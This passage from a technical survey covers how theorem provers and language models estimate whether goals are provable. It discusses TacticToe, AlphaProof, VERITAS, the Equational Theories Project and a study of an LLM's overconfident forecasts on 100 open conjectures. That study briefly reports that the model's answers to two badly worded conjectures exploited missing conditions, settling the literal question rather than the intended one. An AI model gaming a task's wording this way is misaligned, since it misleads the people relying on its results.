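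Such a probability can guide a decision before the search ends. If the gain from acting on a true claim equals the loss from acting on a false one, acting is worthwhile when the probability is above 0.5, so the starting value of 0.3 is too low and 0.68 is high enough. Horvitz and Klein also derived a rule for when further searching is worth the delay.

When a program searches for a proof instead, failure lowers the provability estimate. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a proof lies within the program's reach and, if one does, a 0.2 chance that the program would not have found it yet. The estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.7), or about 0.08. The truth probability may hardly change, because the search might well have failed even if the statement is true. The sevens conjecture, the invented claim about powers of 2, had a truth probability of 0.99 and a 0.02 chance of a proof within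 a year. After a year of searching only for a proof and finding none, its truth probability falls to 0.9898.

These calculations depend on how much of the search is left. In propositional logic this can be measured, because the number of cases is fixed in advance. When statements can refer to "every x" or "some x", the search space can keep growing during the search, so "40% complete" no longer has a clear meaning. Horvitz and Klein left this harder case to future research.

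### TacticToe

TacticToe proves theorems in the proof assistant HOL4, using Monte Carlo tree search to choose which tactics to apply. It ranks tactics by how people proved similar goals. It used to give the same reward for any new goals, however unlikely they were to be provable, so only the ranking of tactics guided the search. In *Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search*, Gauthier (2021) replaced this constant reward with a learned estimate of whether the goals can be proved.

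The estimate comes from a *tree neural network*, which follows the structure of the formula. Every symbol has its own small network. For 2 × (n + 1), the network for "+" takes the vectors for n and 1 and produces a new vector of 16 numbers. The network for "×" combines this vector with the one for 2, and the process continues until one vector represents the whole goal. A final network turns that vector into the estimate.

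Gauthier collected the training examples by running TacticToe for up to 30 seconds on each of 15,948 theorems from the HOL4 library. It proved 8,812. All the examples came from these successful searches, which produced 188,409 goals. Gauthier labelled the 34,021 goals that TacticToe had proved as positive and the rest as negative. Some of the negative goals were surely provable, but the search ended before TacticToe got to them. The network was therefore learning to predict whether TacticToe would prove a goal in a short search, not whether the goal was true.

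The network classified 84.7% of held-out goals correctly. About 82% of the examples were negative, so a rule that always answered "no" would have done nearly as well. However, the search uses the estimates as rewards, so they can help even when few of them would be correct as yes-or-no answers.

When a tactic leaves several goals, TacticToe multiplies their estimates to get the tactic's reward. Three goals with estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.36. If the search then proves the third goal, its factor becomes 1 and the reward rises to 0.72. Gauthier calls the product a lower bound because it assumes that the goals are independent. The product is too low if the goals tend to be provable together, for instance when the same lemma proves two of them.

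With the network, TacticToe proved 8,913 theorems, 101 more than without it. It gained 239 theorems that it hadn't proved without the network but lost 138 others. If the network made no difference, those 377 theorems should have divided about evenly, so the improvement, though only 1.1%, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Together, the two versions proved 9,051 theorems. The network takes at most 10 milliseconds to assess a goal, so people writing their own proofs can also use it to decide when to hand a goal over to TacticToe.

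### What AlphaProof's value measures

AlphaProof is a prover for Lean that Google DeepMind developed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its neural network, which reads the current goal and produces two outputs. The *policy* suggests tactics to try. The *value* estimates how many more tactics the proof needs, not the probability of completing it. It is written as a negative number, so −12 means twelve more tactics.

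Some tactics split a goal into parts that all have to be proved. AlphaProof gives the split the value of its hardest part. If the parts need 2, 3 and 10 tactics, the split's value is −10, whereas adding the parts' values would give −15. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty. A split into two parts of 8 tactics each gets −8, while a split into parts of 2 and 14 gets −14, though both need 16 tactics in total. The rule also avoids a problem in monteCoP, where products shrink toward zero.

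The search formula needs a number between 0 and 1, so AlphaProof converts a count of T tactics, including the one under consideration, into γ^(T − 1), where γ is a constant slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a goal that needs one tactic gets 1, a goal that needs 11 gets 0.90, and a goal that needs 51 gets 0.61. These values are not probabilities that a goal can be proved, since a goal that is certainly provable in 11 tactics still gets 0.90.

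The network also learns only from finished proofs, because training discards failed attempts. The value therefore estimates how long a proof would be if AlphaProof found one. A false goal has no proof whose length could be estimated, and this training does not teach the network to give such a goal a low value.

The search partly makes up for this at splits by favouring the part that looks hardest, because time spent on the easier parts is wasted if that part is impossible.

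### Training on disproofs and variants

AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. For the main stage of training, a language model translated roughly a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. Many translations were wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the final version of this model translated 60% correctly on the first attempt. A mistranslated statement is still useful for training because AlphaProof can try to prove or refute it.

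A program called the matchmaker chose the statements and picked at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each one. A disproof is a proof of the negation, so AlphaProof could learn from its tactics and length in the same way. The matchmaker favoured new statements and those with a mixed record in recent attempts. It gave low priority to statements that AlphaProof always or never proved, dropped those that AlphaProof had disproved, and raised the search budget after failures.

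This record of recent attempts is closer to a provability estimate than the network's value is. It gives AlphaProof's success rate on a particular statement by counting, much as monteCoP counted literals. The matchmaker used the record to select what to attempt, while the value guided the search within each attempt.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained again on *variants* of the target. Google's Gemini model wrote simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, and the most promising became starting points for more. Each target had hundreds of thousands of variants, and a copy of the network trained on them and the target. Hubert and colleagues credit the idea to Pólya, who advised people stuck on a problem to solve a related one first.

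The table gives the results on three test sets. The Olympiad set leaves out geometry problems. The computing budgets are averages per problem, measured on Google's TPU chips.

| Computing per problem | miniF2F | Past Olympiads | Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
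| 500 TPU days, with variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Solving each one took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, and became the first AI system to reach medal standard.

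AlphaProof's ability to disprove statements also helped at the Olympiad. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof searched for up to ten minutes per candidate and refuted 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of those to the hardest.

### Provers without a value function

The published AlphaProof results show the effect of more search and training, but they don't separate the value's contribution from the policy's. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, tested this on a smaller prover that follows AlphaProof's design, with a network of 1.7 billion parameters. Its value estimates how many tactics a proof still needs, and when a goal splits into subgoals, it uses the estimate for the hardest one. With 32 attempts at each of the 244 miniF2F test problems, the prover solved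 195. With every predicted value fixed at zero, it solved 193, and its proofs were about 6% longer. Changing the premise selector had a larger effect, reducing the total to 185 with one rule-based selector and to 165 with MePo, the symbol-matching selector that Sledgehammer also uses.

Those two problems are weak evidence that the value helps, but the test may understate its contribution. Wang and colleagues switched the value off only after it had guided the searches that produced the network's training examples, so the policy may have learned much of what the value could add. The benchmark also left little room for improvement, since the prover solved 188 problems with a sixteenth of the search budget.

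BFS-Prover, which ByteDance released in 2025, has no value function. It uses *best-first search*, always extending the partial proof with the highest score, and calculates the score from the probabilities the policy gave to the proof's tactics. If a partial proof has three tactics with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.1, so a partial proof with a single tactic at 0.2 would rank higher. Since multiplying the probabilities would nearly always favor shorter proofs, BFS-Prover corrects for length. The geometric mean, for example, gives the longer proof 0.46 and the shorter one 0.2. The score measures how likely the policy is to write those tactics and includes no separate estimate of whether the remaining goal can be proved.

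Provers without a value function can compete with those that have one. Wang and colleagues list the 7-billion-parameter BFS-Prover-V2 at 82.4% on miniF2F and their own prover at 79.9%, although the first figure is cumulative and the second is for 32 attempts. Other provers write a complete proof in one go, so they have no intermediate goals to score. One of them, Pythagoras-Prover-4B, reached 86.1% with 32 attempts. These results show that a prover can score highly without a value function, but they don't show that value functions are useless, because the systems also differ in size, training and search method.

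A value that counts tactics can also change what the proofs look like. Wang and colleagues compared versions of their prover on 151 problems that every version solved. During training, the average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, while the typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took more than three times as long to run. The prover had learned to pack several operations into one tactic, which lowers the count without reducing the work by as much. The later proofs may help readers by stating a useful intermediate claim more often, but their denser lines also take more effort to read.

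### A theory of statistical provability

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) analyzes mathematically how scoring errors affect a prover. It defines *statistical provability* as the probability that a given prover finds a proof within a fixed number of calls to the proof assistant, averaged over the problems it is likely to receive. This probability depends on both the prover and the problems, so the same prover may have a high statistical provability on textbook exercises and a low one on research questions.

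An ideal prover limited to the same number of calls as a learned one would give a tactic a score of 1 if the goals it leaves can be finished in the remaining calls, and 0 if they can't. No value in between is possible, because the proof assistant always responds to the same tactic in the same way. A learned score of 0.7 therefore reflects missing information about a fixed outcome, as does a probability of one in ten for a digit of π that hasn't been calculated.

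Suppose the learned scores are never wrong by more than ε, and the prover always takes the tactic with the highest score. Its statistical provability then falls short of the ideal by at most

2 × ε × L,

where L is the average number of calls it makes before it succeeds or runs out of budget. At each step it might prefer a tactic whose score is too high by ε to one whose score is too low by ε, which costs at most 2ε, and these losses add up. With ε = 0.01 and L = 20, the loss is at most 0.4. If the ideal prover could solve 90% of the problems, the learned one would solve at least 50%.

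Sonoda and colleagues conclude that anything that shortens the search, such as a useful lemma, makes scoring errors less harmful. The formula is very conservative. Since the true values are only 0 and 1, a scorer whose errors always stayed below 0.5 would rank every good tactic above every bad one, so its errors would do no harm. Real scorers are probably right most of the time and occasionally badly wrong, which a single worst-case ε describes poorly. The theorem also leaves out backtracking, which most practical provers rely on, and the paper has no experiments. Sonoda and colleagues suggest measuring the quantities in the formula on real provers next.

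### Language models as critics

General-purpose language models can assess a goal without training on proof searches. Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, built a prover that first prompts such a model for five complete proofs. If Lean rejects them all, the prover keeps the steps that Lean accepted and searches from there. The same model also acts as a critic, estimating the probability that each partial proof can be completed in a few more steps. It is instructed to answer 0 if the remaining goal is false. It also estimates the probability that the whole search will succeed, and theorems with an estimate below 0.1 get two rounds of search instead of ten.

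Unlike AlphaProof's value, the forecasts for whole searches can be compared with what happened. The table shows how many theorems the prover went on to solve at each level of confidence, with two models.

| Critic's estimate | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 23 (9%) | 1 of 29 (3%) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 (45%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
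| 0.6 or more | 11 of 13 (85%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |

Both models rank the theorems well, with an AUROC of about 0.86 each when forecasts in the same band are treated as ties. Their calibration is worse, because their forecasts were far too low in the two middle bands. The counts are small, and the low forecasts may have been partly self-fulfilling, since they cut the search short. That effect was probably minor, because rival methods that used their full budgets on the low-rated theorems solved at most two of them.

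Removing the critic increased the number of theorems solved from 212 to 213 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 202 to 207 with GPT-6 Luna. It also made the search 41% more expensive with Haiku and 26% more expensive with Luna. The critic helped by saving money on theorems that the prover would probably not have solved anyway.

In *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for a verdict instead of a probability. Their prover works in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). A proof assistant will accept a tactic that produces a false goal. For example, someone proving 2 < 5 can reduce it to 2 < 7 and 7 < 5, but 7 < 5 is false. After any tactic that could do this, the language model looks for counterexamples to the new goals. If its verdict is that one exists, the prover undoes the step and records the reason, so that its next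 attempt can avoid the same mistake.

The model also checks for true goals that the prover has made needlessly hard. One example concerns a list of data items laid out in memory from a given position. A proof by induction on the list removes the first item, so the rest of the list starts at a later position. If the prover has already fixed the starting position, its induction hypothesis covers only that position and is useless for the rest of the list. A truth probability wouldn't reveal this problem, because the goal is still true.

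On 200 theorems from real Rocq projects, these checks raised the number proved from 118 to 130 with a standard premise selector, and from 128 to 138 with a better one. The model processed 52% more text in the first case and 14% more in the second. The gain is proportionally larger than those from learned values in TacticToe and Wang and colleagues' prover, although the benchmarks are different. This may be because a policy already gives high scores to tactics that usually work, so a second score is often similar, whereas a search for counterexamples can show that a familiar-looking tactic has just created a false goal.

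## The Equational Theories Project: guessing 22 million truth values

Forecasts about open goals are hard to score because outcomes are known only for the goals a prover settles. The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao launched in September 2024, settled about 22 million yes-or-no questions in algebra, so anyone can now compare a guess at any of them with the answer. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues report in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) that volunteers finished the work on April 14, 2025. Lean checked a set of proofs and refutations that imply all the other answers.

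### One pair of laws

The questions concern an operation, ◇, that takes two elements of a set and returns an element of the same set. Addition of whole numbers is one example, but ◇ doesn't have to obey any rule of arithmetic. A *law* is an equation that holds whichever elements replace its letters. Two of the simplest are:

- Law A: x ◇ y = x
- Law B: x ◇ x = x

Law A implies law B in one step, by replacing y with x. The converse is false. If x ◇ y is the larger of x and y on the set {0, 1}, law B holds but law A does not.

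| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

Law B holds, because 0 ◇ 0 = 0 and 1 ◇ 1 = 1. Law A would require 0 ◇ 1 to be 0, but the table gives 1, so the table refutes the implication.

Excluding duplicates, 4,694 laws use the operation at most four times. The volunteers asked whether each law (the *starting law*) implies each of the others (the *target law*), which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Including the trivial cases in which a law implies itself, 8,178,279 answers are yes and 13,855,357 are no. The base rate of "no" is therefore 62.9%, which is also the accuracy of always guessing "no".

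The volunteers needed only 10,657 direct proofs to establish eight million implications, because the others follow from these. Implication is *transitive*, so if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Each implication also has a mirror image, in which ◇ takes its inputs in the opposite order, and proving one proves the other. Automatic provers could find the direct proofs very quickly.

### Refutation by small tables

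An operation on n elements has a table with n² entries, so there are 16 tables for two elements, 19,683 for three and about 4.3 billion for four. The project's programs checked all of them in 165 hours of processor time. Each table refutes every implication from a law it satisfies to a law it breaks, so a table that satisfied 500 laws and broke the other 4,194 would refute about 2.1 million implications.

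In the end, 524 tables refuted 13,632,566 implications, which is 61.9% of all implications and 98.4% of the false ones. Bolan and colleagues give the share of false ones as 96.3%, but that matches their count for three-element tables alone.

There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements, too many to try. Random samples of them added little, since a random table satisfies few laws. Tables built from formulas did much better. One example starts from the law

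x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y).

On the numbers 0 to 10, let x ◇ y be the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11. Working outward from the innermost bracket gives x + 7y, then 8x + 7y, then 8x + 14y, and finally 56x + 99y. This reduces to x, because 56 is one more than a multiple of 11 and 99 is a multiple of 11, so the law holds. But x ◇ x is 8x, so law B fails, and this law does not imply law B. With 11 elements, there are only 121 formulas of the form ax + by to try, compared with 11¹²¹ tables.

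About 820 of the false implications have no finite counterexample. For instance, on any finite set, the law x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z) implies x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x. The implication fails on the integers if x ◇ y is defined as 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where ⌊y/2⌋ is y/2 rounded down. The first law then always holds, but for x = 1 the right-hand side of the second law is 0.

A couple of dozen refutations needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

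### A network that guesses the answers

Bolan and colleagues also trained a small convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring characters, to guess the yes-or-no answer for each pair of laws from their text. They trained it on 60% of the pairs, used 20% to decide when to stop, and tested it on the remaining 20%. It was right on 99.7% of the test pairs, a rate that would mean about 66,000 errors over the whole collection. As a control, they trained the same network on random answers, and its accuracy was 49.99%.

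The project's counts also give the accuracy of three much simpler rules.

| Method | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer no | 62.9% | 8,178,000 |
| Answer yes only if the starting law forces the set to have a single element | 94.8% | 1,156,000 |
| Answer no if one of the 524 tables refutes the implication, otherwise yes | 99.0% | 223,000 |
| Neural network | 99.7% | 66,000 |

The single-element rule works because 1,496 of the laws, including x = y, can hold only on a set with one element. Every law holds on such a set, so each of these 1,496 implies every other law. These implications make up 86% of the yes answers. Some of the 1,496 are easy to recognise because x stands alone on one side and doesn't appear on the other, which forces all elements to be equal. A network could therefore come close to 99.7% accuracy by learning one property of the starting law. The rule based on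 524 tables makes more errors than the network, but all its errors are incorrect yes answers, and each of its no answers comes with a proof.

Bolan and colleagues warn that the network may have learned transitivity instead of anything about the laws. If the training pairs include "A implies B" and "B implies C", the network could work out that A implies C without using the content of either law. They describe testing for this by training the network on the same pattern of answers with the laws shuffled. They had not run that test, but they did retrain the network on much less data.

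| Pairs used for training | Share of all pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2 million | 60% | 99.7% |
| 1.1 million | 5% | 99.6% |
| 220,000 | 1% | 99.3% |
| 110,000 | 0.5% | 98.9% |
| 22,000 | 0.1% | 92.2% |

Deriving every answer by transitivity requires starting from about 600,000 well-chosen answers. The network still did well with 110,000 random ones, so Bolan and colleagues conclude that transitivity alone probably can't explain its accuracy.

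The argument is reasonable, but the network may instead have learned which individual laws imply almost everything. They divided the data by pairs and not by laws, so the network had already seen nearly every law in its test. With 110,000 training pairs, a typical law appears about 23 times as the starting law, which is plenty to learn whether it implies almost everything. With 22,000 pairs it appears about five times, and the network does worse than the single-element rule. A fairer test would use laws the network had never seen. Applying it to the 57,882 laws that use the operation five times, as Bolan and colleagues suggest, would be such a test.

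Some independent evidence suggests that the laws have a structure to learn. Berlioz and Melliès (2026), in *The latent space of equational theories*, generated random tables and calculated how often each law holds in each table. In a table with eight elements, for example, x = y holds for one in eight choices of x and y. They used these frequencies to place the laws on a three-dimensional map and found that the implications between laws follow surprisingly consistent directions. The laws' positions don't depend on the project's answers. A predictor could therefore learn something besides transitivity, though the map doesn't show that this network did.

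### The competition's first stage: verdicts

The network's files compress to about 700 kilobytes, and the complete, correct list of answers compresses to 40 kilobytes, but neither helps a person solve such problems. In March 2026 Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis launched a competition, hosted by the SAIR Foundation, to write a readable cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes that would help cheap language models judge implications. According to Tao's What's new post *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), such models were right about 50% of the time without help and 55–60% with an early cheat sheet.

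In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) tried more than 40 prompts, mainly on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the model's accuracy on 400 hard problems, about half of which have the answer "true".

| Prompt | All problems | True implications | False implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheat sheet | 59.75% | 82.6% | 38.0% |
| Best cheat sheet | 79.25% | 95.9% | 63.4% |

Without help, the model gave the answer "true" far too often. In the best cheat sheet, the first step was to check for laws that force a single element, and the second was to try a list of small tables. An earlier version with the tables first scored 71.8%.

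The improvement did not carry over to the official benchmark, where the best cheat sheet did worse than no cheat sheet, though the simpler earlier version still helped. Cázares had a similar failure with a rule that looked good partly because most of the implications it was tried on were false. On a balanced set, it wrongly rejected 51% of the true implications.

*Birkhoff in 8.7 KB* describes an entry that ranked 85th of 1,061. The entry lists nine operations, each with a quick test for whether a law holds. The model may answer "false" only if it can name a listed operation that satisfies the starting law and breaks the target law. The entry averaged 57.7% over three models and three levels of difficulty. With gpt-oss-120b, it scored 77.8% on normal problems and 49.7% on the hardest, which is no better than chance. Even a model that followed the instructions perfectly would wrongly answer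 "true" whenever every counterexample lay outside the list.

### The second stage: certificates

In the second stage, contestants submitted programs that had to support every answer with a certificate Lean could check. The SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* guide requires a proof if the answer is "true" and a counterexample if it is "false", with no partial credit. A program had up to an hour per problem and could call a language model.

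The scores were much higher than in the first stage because the programs could run conventional searches. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a solver that certified 199 of the 200 official problems and tied for sixth place. Kissas ran it again without a language model, and it solved the same 199. Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026) report certificates for all 1,889 public problems in *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, also without a language model. This result is weaker evidence than an official score because they could practise on those problems.

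True and false answers differ in difficulty because they need different searches. Garrett Birkhoff proved that every true implication has a proof consisting of finitely many substitutions, so a program that tries all possible proofs will eventually find one. If an implication has a finite counterexample, a program that tries all finite tables will eventually find it. If an implication is false but has only infinite counterexamples, both searches run forever, and no program can decide for every pair of equations whether one implies the other. About 820 false implications in the project's data have no finite counterexample, contrary to Cázares's statement that every false case has one.

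Most false implications are easy for a program to refute. Half of the normal problems are false, and the organisers' simplest demonstration solver, which tries small tables and uses no language model, solves 40–50% of all the normal problems. A language model answering from a prompt has to think of a suitable table and check the starting law for every choice of elements. This may be why gpt-oss-120b missed most of the false cases when it had no cheat sheet.

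Infinite counterexamples are also hard for programs to find. Kissas collected 821 false implications, at least 819 of which have no finite counterexample, and Rózsa certified 147 of them. All the certificates used the same infinite operation or its mirror image and covered only six of the 110 starting laws. The same solver proved 197 of 200 true implications that the project had linked only through long chains of intermediate laws.

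### What a guess saves

A solver has to decide whether to look first for a proof or a counterexample. If looking for the wrong one wastes a minute, always starting with counterexamples would waste about 136,000 hours over the whole collection, while following the neural network's guesses would waste about 1,100. Bolan and colleagues suggest using the network this way for the laws that use the operation five times. A wrong guess would only waste time, because the solver would still need a proof or a counterexample.

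Small tables remove most of the network's advantage. After the 524 tables have refuted all the implications they can, 8,178,279 true implications and 222,791 false ones remain, so a remaining implication is true with probability 97.3%. Horvitz and Klein's prover made the same kind of update when it searched for a counterexample and found none. Ma and colleagues write that failure to find a finite model "does not support truth". This is wrong about the odds in this collection, though it is the right rule for accepting an answer. The 97.3% also depends on the reference class. The organisers picked their hard problems to resist the obvious methods, and only about half of them are true, so surviving the tables is much weaker evidence there.

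High average accuracy is also very weak evidence of accuracy on the hardest cases. Implications that only an infinite counterexample can refute make up 0.004% of the collection, so a predictor could get all of them wrong and still score above 99.99%. The network's training and test data came from October 2024, when 362 of the hardest questions were still open, so its 99.7% accuracy doesn't cover those questions.

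A quick check can still help in the middle of a hard problem. Rózsa missed one official problem, where it spent part of its time trying to prove an intermediate law that a two-element table shows cannot follow from the starting law. Kissas doesn't claim that the time saved by a check would have been enough to solve the problem. Sun and colleagues' Rocq prover looks for counterexamples to new goals to avoid this kind of waste.

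Bolan and colleagues think that by using automatic provers so early, they may have missed some more interesting proofs that people could read. For one law, however, the volunteers developed a sophisticated theory before anyone found the finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. They say they would not have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first.

The volunteers also tried to answer every question for finite sets alone. When the paper appeared in December 2025, the only questions still open were whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x on every finite set, and the mirror image of that question. Bolan and colleagues tentatively conjecture that the implication fails, but most of the methods they developed for building counterexamples don't work on it.

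## A language model's odds on 100 open conjectures

Open conjectures have no answer key like the one the Equational Theories Project produced, but a resolution probability is still easy to check because the solver either settles the problem or fails. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ran this test on ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. The conjectures came from geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes, and the team included specialists who could assess the model's solutions.

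### How 100 conjectures became 87

On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures and gave itself at least an even chance of settling each in one or two focused sessions. Half were little known and half better known, though none was famous. Its forecasts ranged from 0.50 to 0.99. It worked on all 100 until September 1, searching the literature, running calculations and using copies of itself as researchers and reviewers. A solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it, and all the solutions now have formal proofs in Lean.

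Khaitan and colleagues then removed 13 of the 100:

- Eight were no longer open when the model made its forecasts. The model had settled two of them while compiling the list. Other mathematicians had published answers to the other six, and the list wrongly described five of these as open.
- Three did not state a clear true-or-false question.
- Two had conditions missing from their wording, and the model's answers exploited the gaps.

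One of the two badly worded conjectures is that every function satisfying a certain equation is quadratic, for all values of a parameter *a* outside a stated range. When *a* is 0, the equation holds automatically, so the model could refute the conjecture with the function ½(x² + y²) + x⁴. This correctly answers the question as written but has no bearing on the intended one.

The model settled nine of the remaining 87 conjectures. People settled three more after the forecasts were made, and these three count as failures for the model. The other 75 stayed open.

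### Forecasts and outcomes

The model's forecasts averaged 0.617, so it should have settled about 54 of the 87. It settled 10.3% of them.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |
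| **All** | **87** | **0.617** | **9** | **10.3%** |

The model was overconfident in every band. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 0.5 every time. Forecasting the observed rate, 9/87, for every problem would have scored about 0.093 (0.103 × 0.897), though nobody knew that rate in advance.

Most of the error comes from the 87 forecasts being too high, by an average of 0.513. Subtracting that amount from each forecast would lower the Brier score to about 0.087, although some forecasts would then be slightly below zero. This is only a little better than the 0.093 from forecasting the base rate every time, so even after the correction, the differences between the forecasts add little to the base rate.

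### How useful the ranking was

The forecasts did better as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems it had given a forecast of 0.75 or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). Someone with time for only 17 problems would have got four solutions by following the ranking, and 1.8 on average by choosing at random.

This evidence is weak. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 87 problems, four or more would have landed in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The nine solutions also represent only about six separate ideas, because one argument settled two of the problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole groups of related problems, they got a 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

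Simply ranking every little-known problem ahead of every better-known one would have worked about as well as the model's forecasts. On the 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, this rule gives an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.718 for the forecasts. Eight of the nine successes were in the little-known half of the list. The forecasts may still add some information beyond how well known a problem is, since their AUROC within the little-known half was 0.730. The model settled one problem in the better-known half, which it had given 0.50, the lowest forecast allowed.

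Khaitan and colleagues also don't report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked harder on the problems it had rated highly, the ranking was partly self-fulfilling, as the low forecasts in VERITAS may have been.

### The effect of choosing the problems

The model chose its own problems, which probably made it look more overconfident than it would have on someone else's list. Suppose it looks through 1,000 conjectures, of which it can settle 50, and lists those it gives at least a 0.5 chance of settling. If it lists all 50 and also a tenth of the other 950, it has sorted more than 90% of the conjectures correctly, but it can settle only about a third of the 145 on its list. The rarer the solvable problems are, the larger the share of overrated ones on the list.

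The model also rejected any conjecture it rated below 0.5, so nobody knows whether it would have settled fewer of those. Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model in one field. They chose that model because, in their experience, it reasoned better about mathematics than Anthropic's Claude Fable, which they did not test in this study.

It is also slightly unclear how much time the forecasts allowed for. The study describes one or two focused sessions, but the model's original list was based on an investigator having several weeks. A forecast of 0.8 could be reasonable for several weeks but far too high for one or two sessions.

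### Mistaking a reduction for a proof

When the model gave a conjecture high odds, it had often noticed real mathematical structure, and in some cases this led to a full solution. More often, it reduced the conjecture to a simpler-looking claim that it could not prove. Its only forecast of 0.90 was for a conjecture about the index of a certain surface, which is the number of independent ways to deform the surface that reduce its area. The model reduced the conjecture to a family of inequalities but could not prove them. It gave 0.85 to a conjecture that another surface has index four, and reduced that one to the signs of two explicit quantities. Lean confirms the reduction, but the signs are still unproved.

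Numerical checks sometimes made the remaining step look safer than it was. A quantity would be clearly positive or clearly negative in the calculations, but would approach zero as some parameter approached an extreme value. Ambiguous sources and outdated literature also made some problems seem closer to a solution than they were.

A prover such as TacticToe multiplies its estimates for all the remaining goals. If a reduction has a 90% chance of working and the claim it leaves has a 10% chance of being proved, the forecast for the conjecture should be 9%. The model's numbers look more like estimates for the reduction alone, though the study did not test this explanation.

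### What the Lean certificates cover

Khaitan and colleagues produced 13 formal proofs, about 13,000 lines in all, for the nine successes and four of the excluded problems. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and the proofs have no gaps and use no axioms beyond Mathlib's three standard ones.

Mathlib still lacks much of the geometry that these conjectures need, including the theory of varifolds, which are a generalised kind of surface. The files state whatever is missing as a hypothesis and prove the rest from there. For two linked conjectures about magnetic fields, for example, the file assumes a compactness lemma and derives the results from it. The kernel would accept the file even if the lemma were wrong. The four files that Khaitan and colleagues call essentially unconditional all concern excluded problems, so the nine successes all depend on some geometry that Lean hasn't checked. The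 abstract mentions such assumptions for only "a couple of questions".

One of those four is easy to check without Lean. Three mathematicians had conjectured that a certain measure of a convex body's surface, which gives less weight to parts far from the origin, is always below 2. For a cube in d dimensions with sides of length 2a, centred on the origin, the measure equals

2d × e^(−a²/4) × erf(a/2)^(d−1),

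where erf is the error function from statistics. Setting d = 9 and a = 2.4 gives 2.01, so the conjecture is false.

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original, so Khaitan and colleagues used a *back-translation* test. One language model translated each formal statement into literal English, with instructions to preserve any mistakes, and another compared the result with the original statement. The test found faults in earlier drafts. One theorem had lost part of its conclusion, and another was missing a scale factor, which would have made one of its hypotheses meaningless.

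All 13 final files passed, including those for the two badly worded conjectures. The informal wording of those two omitted the same conditions as the formal versions, so they agreed. Finding that kind of mistake takes someone who knows what the conjecture's authors meant.

### Confidence while writing a proof

A related model did much better when it forecast its own success as it worked. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science and to state their confidence as they wrote. Three AI judges then voted on each proof.

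| Model | Proofs accepted | Typical calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three effort settings | 12–18% | 4–12 points |
| GPT-5.5, two effort settings | 10–11% | 17–19 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, three effort settings | About 2% | About 2 points |

An error of 4 to 12 percentage points is far smaller than the 51-point gap in Khaitan and colleagues' study. The models in this test didn't choose the theorems, and they gave their confidence after starting on the proof, when weak steps may already have been visible. Either difference could explain the smaller error. The judges were also AI models, although a human author checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct.

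Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest error, but Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show it could identify the few proofs that were accepted.

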